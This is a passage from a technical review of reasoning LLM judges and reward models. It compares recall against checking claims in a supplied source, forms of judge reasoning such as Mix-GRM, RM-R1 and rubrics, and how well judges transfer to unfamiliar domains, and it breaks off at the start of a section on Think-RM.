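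Meaningless text can help too. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, compared with about 27.9% for ordinary reasoning. Much of the gain on a single attempt therefore seems to come from the extra computation rather than the content of the reasoning. When the model had many attempts at each question, real reasoning had a clearer advantage.

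A judge may gain less from reasoning than these results suggest, because the right answer is often in front of it, and recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. Some models can name the club where Oasis played its first gig but can't name the band when given the club. Calderon and colleagues found that most models did worse on such reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could choose from a list. If a judge recognises an answer immediately, it doesn't need to reason to recall it. This may be one reason why Zhang and colleagues found only small, and sometimes negative, effects on knowledge questions when they turned on reasoning in Qwen3 judges.

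### Invented support

The same process that recalls a useful fact can produce a false one, which the judge may then treat as evidence. Suppose a judge has to choose between two responses about who was the tenth king of Nepal. One correctly names Birendra, and the other names Mahendra, who was the ninth. The judge lists the kings in order but invents an extra one near the beginning. This moves every later king down one place, so Mahendra becomes the tenth and the judge picks the wrong response. Each step after the first mistake is sound, so the reasoning looks like a careful check.

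Gekhman and colleagues compared how often chains of thought with and without false facts led to right answers. They sampled 100 chains per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a model with web search check the facts in each one. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

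These gaps overstate the harm from false facts, because hard questions lead to both invented facts and wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared chains for the same question. They plotted the success rate of chains with false facts against that of chains without them and fitted a line, which had a slope of 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other. They take a slope below 1 as evidence of harm. But random error in the success rates of chains without false facts would also lower the slope, and some questions had as few as 10 chains in a group, so the harm is plausible but its size is uncertain.

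*No Free Labels* comes closer to testing this in judges. In one condition, each judge wrote its own answer to the question and then used it as the reference. This raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on pairs from questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. None of the other four judges improved on the questions they had got wrong. Most of these drops are too small to be conclusive on their own, and the results were mixed when judges graded single responses. Still, the results suggest that answering first helps when the judge's answer is correct, but may make its judgments less accurate when the answer is wrong.

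Checking the facts in a chain of thought can improve accuracy. When Gekhman and colleagues kept only chains whose facts were all correct, expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But their checker used web search, and a judge with web search could look up the disputed claim directly.

### The factuality and knowledge categories

RewardBench 2's Factuality category and JudgeBench's knowledge category both test judges without giving them a source, but their scores aren't directly comparable because RewardBench 2 has four responses per question and JudgeBench has two. A judge that knows 40% of the answers and guesses on the rest would score 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 55% with four responses and 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 70% with two.

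The score could be even lower if the judge has to find a separate error in each wrong response. Suppose it notices each error 40% of the time, independently, never rejects the correct response, and guesses among the responses it hasn't rejected. It would score 70% on pairs but only about 41% with four responses. A reward model that drops from 70% on one benchmark to 41% on the other may therefore be equally good at spotting errors on both.

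*Beyond Rubrics* shows its judges all four responses together in random order, which also gives them information that a scorer reading one response at a time lacks. If three responses date an event to 1969 and the fourth to 1971, the judge has some reason to prefer 1969 even if it knows nothing about the event. This clue is useful when the wrong responses contain different errors, but misleading when they share one. With two responses, a disagreement shows only that at least one is wrong. A judge could therefore do well on Factuality partly by comparing responses, and would lose that advantage when it had to check a single response.

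On JudgeBench's 154 knowledge pairs, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a modest effect of reasoning would be hard to detect. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a second part of JudgeBench, with 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would add some precision. A tester could learn more by first asking the judge each question directly, as Krumdick and colleagues did, and then reporting the effect of reasoning separately for questions the judge can and can't answer.

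### Judging against a supplied text

If the prompt contains a source document, the judge no longer has to recall the facts from memory. It can compare each claim in the response with the relevant passage. Reasoning can help with this, and Chegini and colleagues found that it generally improved accuracy at detecting unsupported answers.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested the same judges with and without the source. In one case, a system was asked what people typically pay to build an extra storey on their home. It found three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. The judge found nothing wrong with this reply in three runs without the passages, but when given them, it identified a range of $100–$300 per square foot in the first one.

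Judges were much more accurate when they could see the source document on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, the lowest score with the document was far above the highest without it.

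These judges may still know a fair amount about the claims. The label depends on whether the document supports a claim, and a claim can be true without that support. In the house extension example, a judge with perfect knowledge of building costs still couldn't tell whether three unseen passages mentioned them. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a judge needs the source to check whether a response is faithful to it, but much weaker evidence about how well judges recognise true claims from memory.

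The judge often needs only a small part of the source. In the same study, giving it the most relevant 11% of the text preserved 98% of the recall it had with the full source. The wrong text can increase false complaints. When the researchers substituted a plausible but unrelated document of the same length, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free response. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence from the true source for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free response.

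Long reasoning may be unnecessary even with the right source. Kumar and colleagues also tested a small model trained only to decide whether one statement follows from another. It wrote no reasoning, and a program combined its decisions about each claim and each piece of evidence. On text grounded in a source, it found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the language-model judge, and made about a quarter fewer false complaints. It did badly on summaries, which often paraphrase the source, with a balanced accuracy of 0.522. A team that checks responses against documents could therefore try a small checker like this first and use a language-model judge for text that paraphrases the source.

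## Choosing the form of reasoning

Before giving a verdict, some of the judges described so far re-solved a maths problem, some traced a program, and others listed the merits of two stories. A judge that lists merits when it should be solving the problem may gain nothing from the extra text, so a developer has to choose what kind of reasoning to ask for as well as whether to ask for any.

### Breadth and depth

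Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, to reason in two ways and in a mixture of the two that they call Mix-GRM. They started with ordinary explanations of verdicts, written by DeepSeek-V3, and had a language model split each into units, usually three to five. Each unit contains a principle, a judgment that applies it to both answers, and a sub-verdict that names the better answer on that principle. For example, a unit might have the principle "reply in the user's language", the judgment that only answer B does so, and the sub-verdict B.

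They then rebuilt the units into two forms:

- For breadth, they sampled at least two explanations of the same pair, merged principles that meant the same thing and dropped the rarest ones. Each remaining principle kept the majority sub-verdict.
- For depth, a model first solved the user's task itself. It then picked at most three principles, threw away the old judgments and judged both answers again using its own solution.

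Depth helps, for example, on a chemistry question about which of several reactions is most likely. One answer correctly picks zinc displacing silver. The other discusses every option at length and picks magnesium displacing potassium, which is wrong because potassium is the more reactive metal. The breadth judge preferred the second answer for its thoroughness, while the depth judge worked out the reaction and chose the first.

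In another example, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan. One answer is in Japanese, and the other is more detailed but in English. The breadth judge started with the language mismatch and chose the Japanese answer. The depth judge focused on the history and chose the English one. Both examples are hand-picked, and in the second, replying in the wrong language is a clear fault rather than a matter of taste.

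The model first went through supervised training, in which it imitated about 9,000 explanations, and then reinforcement learning on about 21,000 pairs, with a reward that depended only on the verdict. Mix-GRM's supervised training used breadth explanations for preference tasks and depth explanations for correctness tasks. A comparison model learned from the original, unstructured explanations. The table gives average accuracy (%) over five benchmarks.

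| Form of reasoning | Preference, supervised only | Correctness, supervised only | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After supervised training alone, breadth raised accuracy by 1.1 points on preference tasks and lowered it by 2.0 points on correctness tasks, compared with unstructured reasoning. Depth did the opposite, lowering accuracy by 2.3 points on preference tasks and raising it by 0.6 points on correctness tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that using the wrong form for a task directly lowers accuracy.

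The results after reinforcement learning support only half of that conclusion. Breadth still scored almost 5 points below unstructured reasoning on correctness. But depth tied with breadth on preference, and both beat unstructured reasoning by about 2 points. This is possibly because the reward left the depth judge free to change what it wrote about chat answers, so "depth" may no longer describe its reasoning there well. For a developer who wants a single form for everything, depth is the better choice. It had higher overall accuracy (74.4% against 71.3%) and used fewer tokens per verdict (702 on average, against 824).

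### What the preference score contains

The tie on preference is less informative than it looks because the category mixes several kinds of task, including instruction following and RM-Bench's Chat pairs, which test factual correctness. Neither category includes safety. These are some of the individual results after reinforcement learning, in per cent. RMB is a benchmark covering 49 real-life scenarios.

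| Task | Unstructured | Breadth | Depth | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 65.8 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 65.9 |
| RMB, helpfulness | 73.8 | 79.2 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
| RM-Bench, Chat | 68.5 | 70.1 | 75.6 | 72.7 |
| RewardBench, maths | 86.4 | 69.3 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| PPE, maths | 84.1 | 75.2 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| RM-Bench, code | 61.7 | 58.0 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 62.0 | 55.7 | 61.8 | 65.8 |

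Depth tied with breadth on preference only because of RM-Bench's Chat pairs, where solving the task first helps to expose a false statement. Without those pairs, breadth would lead by about 71.2% to 69.9%. The human votes in PPE are the best evidence about taste, and all four models scored within 0.2 points of each other on them, so the form of reasoning evidently made no difference to how well the models predicted what users like.

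Most of the accuracy lost by using breadth is lost on maths. On RewardBench's maths pairs, the breadth judge scored 17 points below the unstructured one, perhaps because a wrong solution can still score well on clarity, completeness and several other principles that don't depend on whether its answer is correct. On factual questions, depth was no better than unstructured reasoning, as one would expect if the judge often lacks the fact it needs.

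The mixed model was the most accurate overall, and it beat the specialised judges even on their own kinds of task. But it led the depth judge by only 1.6 points on preference and 1.0 on correctness, and two separately trained models can differ by that much because of randomness in training.

Reinforcement learning also increased how often the mixed model used the intended form for a task, from 73% after supervised training to 95%, although the reward did not depend on form. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned on its own which form suits each task. But supervised training had already taught it the pairing, so reinforcement learning may only have strengthened an existing tendency. A better test would start from examples that paired forms and tasks at random.

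### Comparison with a discriminative scorer

Zhang and colleagues also compare Mix-GRM with Skywork-Reward-8B, a discriminative scorer from 2024. Both reasoning judges in this table have completed reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 93.9 | 79.7 | 72.4 | 74.4 | 61.7 | 76.5 |
| Unstructured reasoning judge | 89.0 | 74.0 | 78.8 | 78.5 | 64.0 | 76.9 |
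| Mix-GRM | 91.8 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 |

The scorer was ahead on both versions of RewardBench and behind on the other three benchmarks. The unstructured judge matched the scorer on average, so nearly all of Mix-GRM's 2.9-point lead over the scorer came from the form of its reasoning. The scorer is built on an older model, Llama-3.1-8B, and was trained on different data, so the comparison can't show how a scorer with Mix-GRM's base model and training data would have done.

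The training data may have mattered a good deal. Chen and colleagues, who built the reasoning judge RM-R1, found that in one source of the Skywork preference data, every rejected answer contained a formatting marker that the chosen answers lacked. That source supplied about 30% of the pairs and mostly covered maths and code. A scorer trained on those pairs could learn to look for the marker instead of mistakes. Chen and colleagues dropped the source from their own training data, and they also flag the Skywork models' RewardBench scores for possible contamination. In their tests, a Skywork scorer of this size got 60.6% of RM-Bench's maths pairs and 54.5% of its code pairs right. Mix-GRM scored 82.5% on maths and 66.6% on code.

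### Classifying the task first

RM-R1 picks a form of reasoning for each prompt. It is instructed to start by labelling the task as "reasoning" or "chat". Reasoning tasks involve maths, code, specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. For these, the model writes its own solution and then compares both answers with it. Chat tasks cover open-ended and factual conversation, rewriting and safety. For these, the model writes a rubric suited to the question, weights each criterion, justifies the weights and then compares the answers.

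Chen and colleagues added the parts of this method one at a time to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested each version on RewardBench.

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| + reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| + rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| + classification | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
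| + imitation of stronger models (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Plain reinforcement learning, with no instructions about how to reason, produced 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. It added 7.2 points in Chat Hard and 8.1 in Reasoning, although the paper describes its effect there as slight. Of the later steps, classification had the clearest effect. It added 2.1 points in Reasoning, or about 30 pairs, plausibly because the previous version had to write a rubric even for maths problems. The rubrics added about 5 correct verdicts in Chat Hard and 8 in Safety, which could be luck. No trained version beat the original model on ordinary chat.

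A model that already reasons at length may not need the classification step. Chen and colleagues also trained versions of RM-R1 from DeepSeek's reasoning models, and in the published prompt for these they asked only for a verdict. At 32 billion parameters, this version averaged 81.5% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 81.2% for the version that classifies. It scored much higher on RM-Bench's maths pairs (91.8% against 80.2%) and lower on RMB (69.8% against 73.0%). The two versions started from different models, so the prompt may explain little of these differences. The same caution applies to the two RM-R1 judges that scored 25 points apart on creative writing.

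Chen and colleagues also trained the 32B model to give verdicts directly. With the full training data, it averaged 77.4%, compared with 81.2% for RM-R1. The gap was only 0.5 points on RewardBench but 7.1 on RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness, so reasoning can apparently help outside maths and code. Part of the gap may come from reinforcement learning, which the direct judge did not have. However, in a smaller comparison without reinforcement learning, on about 9,000 examples, the reasoning version still led by 5.1 points on RMB, though it had the advantage of learning from stronger models' explanations.

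### When a rubric misleads

A judge that classifies questions can choose the wrong form of reasoning, because the boundary between "specialist knowledge" and "factual conversation" is vague. One of Chen and colleagues' examples asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, which the judge classified as chat. The version trained with reinforcement learning alone wrote a rubric that gave 40% to relevance, 30% to comprehensiveness and 30% to clarity, but nothing to accuracy. It chose the longer list of symptoms, the wrong choice according to the label. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% and chose the other answer.

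RM-R1's verdict matched the label, but its reasons were only partly sound. It marked down the longer list for including vision loss, which it called untypical, although sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause loss of sight. The judge had a good rubric that included checking the facts, but the rubric could not provide the medical knowledge needed to check them.

Writing a new rubric for every prompt can make a judge less accurate. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Qwen3-8B scored 57.0% on RewardBench 2 without a rubric and 50.6% with rubrics it wrote itself. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the rubrics, the average returned to 57.0%, but with large differences between categories. The last row of the table shows the paper's alternative, one reusable guide per category that describes how to compare answers and what to prioritise.

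| Guidance for Qwen3-8B | Factuality | Focus | Math | Precise Instruction Following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 74.4 | 59.0 | 30.0 | 69.6 |
| New rubric for each prompt | 50.5 | 77.4 | 62.7 | 41.1 | 53.4 |
| One guide per category | 64.3 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 42.8 | 93.3 |

The rubrics helped on tasks where the prompt states what a good answer must do, and hurt most on safety, where the prompt doesn't state the policy. The rubric writer had only the prompt, so it could not predict how the answers would differ. In a sample of failures, the most common fault was a missing criterion (34.2%), followed by a misaligned or overly rigid one (24.1%). RM-R1 avoids part of this problem because it writes its rubric with access to both answers.

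The reusable guides had another advantage, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote them from 100 labelled cases per category and the method kept the version that scored best on those cases. The guides could therefore reflect the benchmark's refusal policy, which probably explains much of the 24-point gain on safety. Setting aside 100 cases also left only 60 prompts for testing Precise Instruction Following, so the figures in that column are rough.

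Other studies also found that the quality of a rubric matters more than having one. *C2* (2026) took 300 examples for which a model had written both good and bad rubrics. The good ones raised a Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 61.0% to 74.7%, and the bad ones lowered it to 49.3%. A randomly chosen rubric made little difference, at 62.4%. In *RubricBench* (2026), self-written rubrics raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 38.8% to 57.8%. Rubrics written by people added roughly another 26 points across the models tested, because the judges were much better at applying good criteria than at thinking of them.

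### Reading the answers twice

*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that judges spread their attention over too many criteria and examine none of them properly. In the first pass, the paper's judge picks one to three criteria from a fixed list, such as factual accuracy, safety or clarity, and notes specific problems in each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those notes and applies an order of priorities that suits the task. For factual and technical questions, the order is correctness, method, then presentation. For creative work, it is the user's intention, the quality of the content, then creativity.

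They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters this way and then removed parts of the method. The table gives average accuracy over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB.

| Version | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Both steps in a single pass | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| Two passes, without picking criteria | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| First pass only | 80.0 | 81.7 |

Splitting the work into two passes added about one point. With only one pass, the judge tended to give too much weight to small flaws it had just listed. Two passes without chosen criteria did worse than one pass with them, so the criteria seem to matter more than the second pass. The 14B judge was most accurate with two passes. Three or four lowered its accuracy, possibly because it began to find faults that weren't there.

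The 8B judge also beat RM-R1's 32B versions, but its single-pass version already matched them, so the second pass can't explain most of that result. A newer base model and different training data are more likely causes. The two-pass 8B judge took 9.5 seconds per comparison, while a 70B scorer that averaged 78.8% took 0.25 seconds.

*Think Twice* recommends few criteria, whereas breadth uses many. The two methods still partly agree, because Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the ten most frequent principles worked better than keeping all of them. No study has compared the two approaches on the same model and data. Judges of proofs became more consistent when they reasoned in a fixed structure, so some structure is probably useful even when the best number of criteria is unclear.

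### A procedure for choosing

A developer who has decided to use a reasoning judge could choose its form of reasoning as follows:

1. Use a program for any requirement that a program can check. On RewardBench 2's exact constraints, such as avoiding a letter, the four judges in Zhang and colleagues' study scored only 26–38% after reinforcement learning, and guessing scores 25%.
2. If an answer can be right or wrong, have the judge write its own answer before it evaluates the others. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), this cut the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-4B accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, on problems it could nearly always solve.
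3. Test how often the judge's own answers are right. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found that solving ability predicts judging ability much better when judges use their own answers as references. If the judge usually fails, give it a reference answer or a source, because its own wrong answer can mislead it.
4. If the verdict depends on a policy or a house style, write one guide for that kind of task and test it on labelled pairs. For safety, a written rubric helped mid-sized Qwen3 judges more than thinking did.
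5. If neither answer is wrong, try a short list of criteria, and compare it with a quick verdict on the same pairs. The form of reasoning made no difference on PPE's human votes, so the cheapest option may do just as well.
6. If prompts of all kinds arrive together, have the judge classify each one first, and count medical, legal and other factual questions as correctness tasks even when they look like chat.

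## Transfer to unfamiliar domains

A developer can fit a judge's reasoning to the tasks they expect, but a reward model in use also meets prompts and answers unlike its training data. Researchers call such data out-of-distribution. It can differ from the training data in several ways, often at once:

- **New topic.** A reward model that learned from maths problems has to judge answers about contract law.
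- **New type of task.** A reward model that learned which chatbot answers people like has to pick the working program out of two.
- **Answers from a new model.** The questions stay the same, but the model answering them has a different style and makes different mistakes. Such a change probably helped push a Skywork scorer below chance on PPE's maths pairs.

Comparing two reward models on both familiar and unfamiliar data is more useful than comparing one model's accuracy across the two. A single model's difference in accuracy means little, because the test sets also differ in difficulty and label noise. If a judge and a scorer have the same base model and training data, and the judge trails by 2 points on familiar data but leads by 6 on unfamiliar data, the judge transfers better.

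### Where the claim comes from

Much of the belief that reasoning judges transfer better goes back to October 2024, when Mahan and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one experiment, they trained all of them on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 pairs about general instruction following. On new UltraFeedback pairs, the discriminative scorers, the direct judge and the best reasoning judge all scored about 73–74%. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9%, the direct judge scored 78.9%, and the scorers did worse than both. The original model, which reasoned but had no training as a judge, scored 77.8%.

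The reasoning judge's 3-point lead over the direct judge is weaker evidence than it looks. The reasoning judge's score comes from a majority vote over 32 chains of thought, which added 3.8 points on RewardBench. With a single chain, it would have scored about 78%, roughly level with the direct judge. Most of the lead also came from Safety, where the reasoning judge scored 91.0% and no trained model without reasoning exceeded 81.8%. That gap accounts for at least 2.3 of the 3 points overall.

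The other experiment, which trained on maths, code and logic problems from UltraInteract, gives a much clearer result. On new pairs from UltraInteract, discriminative scorers led with about 94%, against 90.2% for the reasoning judge. On RewardBench's Reasoning category, also maths and code, the Bradley-Terry scorer did worse than guessing, the best direct judge scored 70.8% and the reasoning judge 87.2%. Even if voting added 5 points to the reasoning judge's score, reasoning itself added more than 10. The gap of over 20 points between the scorer and the direct judge can't come from reasoning, because neither of them reasons.

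A scorer that does worse than chance must have learned to favor something that accompanies wrong answers in the new data. Writing style is a plausible candidate. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solutions are written by humans, so a scorer that prefers the usual style of language models will often reject them.

On RewardBench's other categories, the untrained judge was the most accurate, at 78.0%. The reasoning judge trained on UltraInteract scored 75.0%, and the reward models without reasoning did badly. Training on maths and code therefore made the reasoning judge slightly less accurate on these categories. A developer who can't get training data close to the intended use should include an untrained judge when comparing judges.

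The source of the reasoning used for training also matters. Mahan and colleagues trained one judge on explanations from a model that had seen the correct verdict. It matched their best reasoning judge on familiar data but fell below the untrained model on RewardBench. A judge trained only on GPT-4's reasoning scored 70.5% on RewardBench. When GPT-4 supplied just the first round of examples and the judge then learned from its own successful reasoning, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 78.3% over the later rounds. Mahan and colleagues suspect that a judge can imitate another model's reasoning on familiar prompts but stops doing so on new ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because when training started from Llama-3.1-70B's reasoning instead, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 77.1% to 63.4% over successive rounds.

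### Transfer without reasoning

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested the generative format on its own. They trained a discriminative scorer and a direct judge on the same 400,000 preference pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. HHH-Alignment, one of the two unfamiliar tests, covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Base model | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
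|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Discriminative scorer | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct judge | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Discriminative scorer | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Direct judge | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

The scorer was more accurate than the direct judge on familiar data and less accurate on unfamiliar data at both sizes, although neither model writes any reasoning. Comparing a scorer with a reasoning judge can therefore make an advantage seem to come from reasoning when a direct judge would also have had it. Some of that advantage may come from evaluating both answers together.

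Wang, Gan and colleagues think the scorer overfits. The Bradley-Terry penalty gives a capable language model a strong training signal and a simple task, so the model can quickly learn whatever separates the training pairs. A direct judge has to process an instruction and two answers in one text, which makes that shortcut harder to learn. They call their evidence for this preliminary.

Using a language model's own output probabilities does not always help. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied implicit reward models, which compute the reward from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words of an answer. With the same data, loss function and language model, these often transferred worse than a scorer with an added layer, because they relied more on the particular words used. A direct judge instead reads the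 answer and then predicts a verdict. The benefit seems to depend on asking the model for a verdict, not just on keeping its output layer.

### Fourteen subjects and four designs

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, ran the broadest controlled comparison. They crossed two choices, whether the reward model writes out a check and whether it judges the whole solution or each step:

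- The whole-solution scorer outputs the probability that the final answer is right.
- The step scorer gives each step a score, and the lowest becomes the score of the solution.
- The whole-solution judge writes a check before its verdict and averages over several checks, as in *Generative Verifiers*.
- The step judge, modelled on ThinkPRM, stops at the first step it considers wrong and accepts a solution only if every step passes. Its score is also an average.

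In mathematics, the results matched earlier work. The base models had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the training data was PRM800K, in which people had labelled every step. In best-of-16 selection on two maths sets, the whole-solution judge did best, slightly ahead of the step judge, followed by the step scorer and then the whole-solution scorer. The 1.5B whole-solution scorer did worse than a majority vote, which takes the most common of the 16 answers.

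For the main experiment, Lee and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law, history, health and engineering. The training data contained about 84,000 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a larger Llama model labelled their steps. The reward models started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The table shows the percentage of the time each method picked a right answer from 16 solutions.

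| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Whole-solution scorer | Step scorer | Whole-solution judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (familiar) | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

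The whole-solution judge was the most accurate in every row. With Llama-3.1-70B, the strongest solver, the scorers barely improved on a majority vote, while this judge improved on it by 4 points. Lee and colleagues found the same overall pattern with two other base models, including Qwen3-8B.

They describe the step judge as not competitive. That is fair relative to the whole-solution judge, but the step judge was within 2 points of both scorers in every row and beat them in the last two.

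The whole-solution judge led the better scorer by 5.0 points on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, the only solver in the training data, and by 2.0 to 4.2 points on solutions by the other solvers. The table therefore doesn't show that the judge's advantage grows on unfamiliar answers. All 14 subjects were in the training data, so the experiment mainly shows that one reasoning judge can cover many subjects.

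Three further tests come closer to measuring performance on unfamiliar topics. Without any new training, the whole-solution judge was the most accurate on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. On MedQA and LEXam, which test medicine and law, both judges clearly beat both scorers. The whole-solution judge beat the step judge on solutions by SmolLM3-3B and roughly tied with it on solutions by Gemma. The exams were new, but the training subjects included health and law, so the MedQA and LEXam results show transfer to new questions in related fields.

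Two other differences favor the judges. They learned from checks written by the larger QwQ-32B, while the scorers learned only from labels. Each judge's score in these tests averages ten checks. On solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, the whole-solution judge took 0.0571 seconds per solution and the scorers took 0.0005, so the judge was about 114 times slower.

### Why judging each step did worse

The result for step judges contradicts the common view that generative process reward models transfer well across domains. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists such transfer as one of their strengths. Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for their different result: the length of the solutions and how they filtered the training data.

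The argument about length treats a solution as a chain in which every step has to hold. If uₜ is the probability that step t is right, given that the earlier steps are right, then the probability that a solution with T steps is right is:

p = u₁ × u₂ × … × u_T, so log p = log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log u_T

A reward model that estimates each uₜ makes an error in each term, and the errors add up. Suppose that their average variance is at least σ², that errors more than k steps apart are unrelated, and that the covariance between nearby errors is never below −ρ. Then:

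expected squared error in log p ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

If the errors are independent and have a variance of 0.01 per step, the typical error in log p is 0.2 for the 4-step solution and 0.4 for the 16-step one. The estimates of p are then typically off by factors of about 1.2 and 1.5, respectively. For a step judge, the randomness of its sampled text adds to the variance.

For whole-solution reward models, Lee and colleagues prove that the error stays below a limit that does not depend on T. But they assume that the variance of the error also has such a limit, and whole-solution judges could easily be less accurate on long solutions too. The proof therefore describes precisely how step errors build up, but experiments are needed to show whether whole-solution judges avoid the problem.

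The experiments partly support the argument. As solutions got longer, the accuracy of both step designs fell considerably relative to that of the whole-solution designs. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and the gain over a majority vote was −0.61 for the step judge, −0.06 for the step scorer, 0.32 for the whole-solution scorer and 0.40 for the whole-solution judge. With so few subjects, only the step judge's correlation is clearly different from zero.

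Longer solutions also give the solver more chances to make a mistake and then correct it. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Step designs did especially badly on these, and a step judge that stops at the first mistake never reaches the correction. Rejecting such a solution is a failure if the user only needs the final answer, but may not be if the user is checking a proof.

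A whole-solution judge could accept these solutions just because it recognises the answer. To test this, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and kept the final step. Both whole-solution designs performed much worse, so they were evidently using the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

The filtering explanation is that the step judge sees too few long solutions in training because the filter removes too many of them. Lee and colleagues kept a check by QwQ-32B as a training example only if it agreed with the labels. For a whole-solution judge, only one verdict has to match, while for a step judge, every verdict up to the first error has to match. If QwQ-32B agreed with the label on 90% of steps, independently, a check of 4 correct steps would be kept 66% of the time and a check of 12 only 28%.

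The actual filter kept 51.1% of the checks for the whole-solution judge and 28.0% for the step judge. Engineering lost the most, keeping only 13.5% of the step judge's checks. Lee and colleagues measured the effect on length with the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of steps the training solutions would have to gain or lose to match the test solutions in length. It was 0.2 before filtering, and after filtering it was 0.5 for the whole-solution judge and 3.1 for the step judge. The step judge tended to gain less over a majority vote in subjects where the distance was larger (a correlation of −0.63).

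However, loosening the filter helped little. It raised the share of surviving checks to 45.5% and cut the distance to 2.0, but accuracy on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, still far below the whole-solution judge's 70.0%. Relabeling the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash gave almost the same result. If missing long solutions were the main cause, removing a third of the mismatch should have helped more. Errors that build up from step to step are a better explanation, though noisy step labels may also contribute.

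### Short and long reasoning

In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) varied how much the judge writes. They trained three judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 6,000 human preferences from HelpSteer2. The first learned from short explanations written by people, the second from short explanations written by QwQ-32B, and the third from the long reasoning QwQ-32B produced before its explanations. For the third, they sampled ten chains of thought per pair and kept the longest one that reached the right verdict. Think-RM is the third judge after further reinforcement learning. HelpSteer3 resembles the training data but is more varied and harder. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

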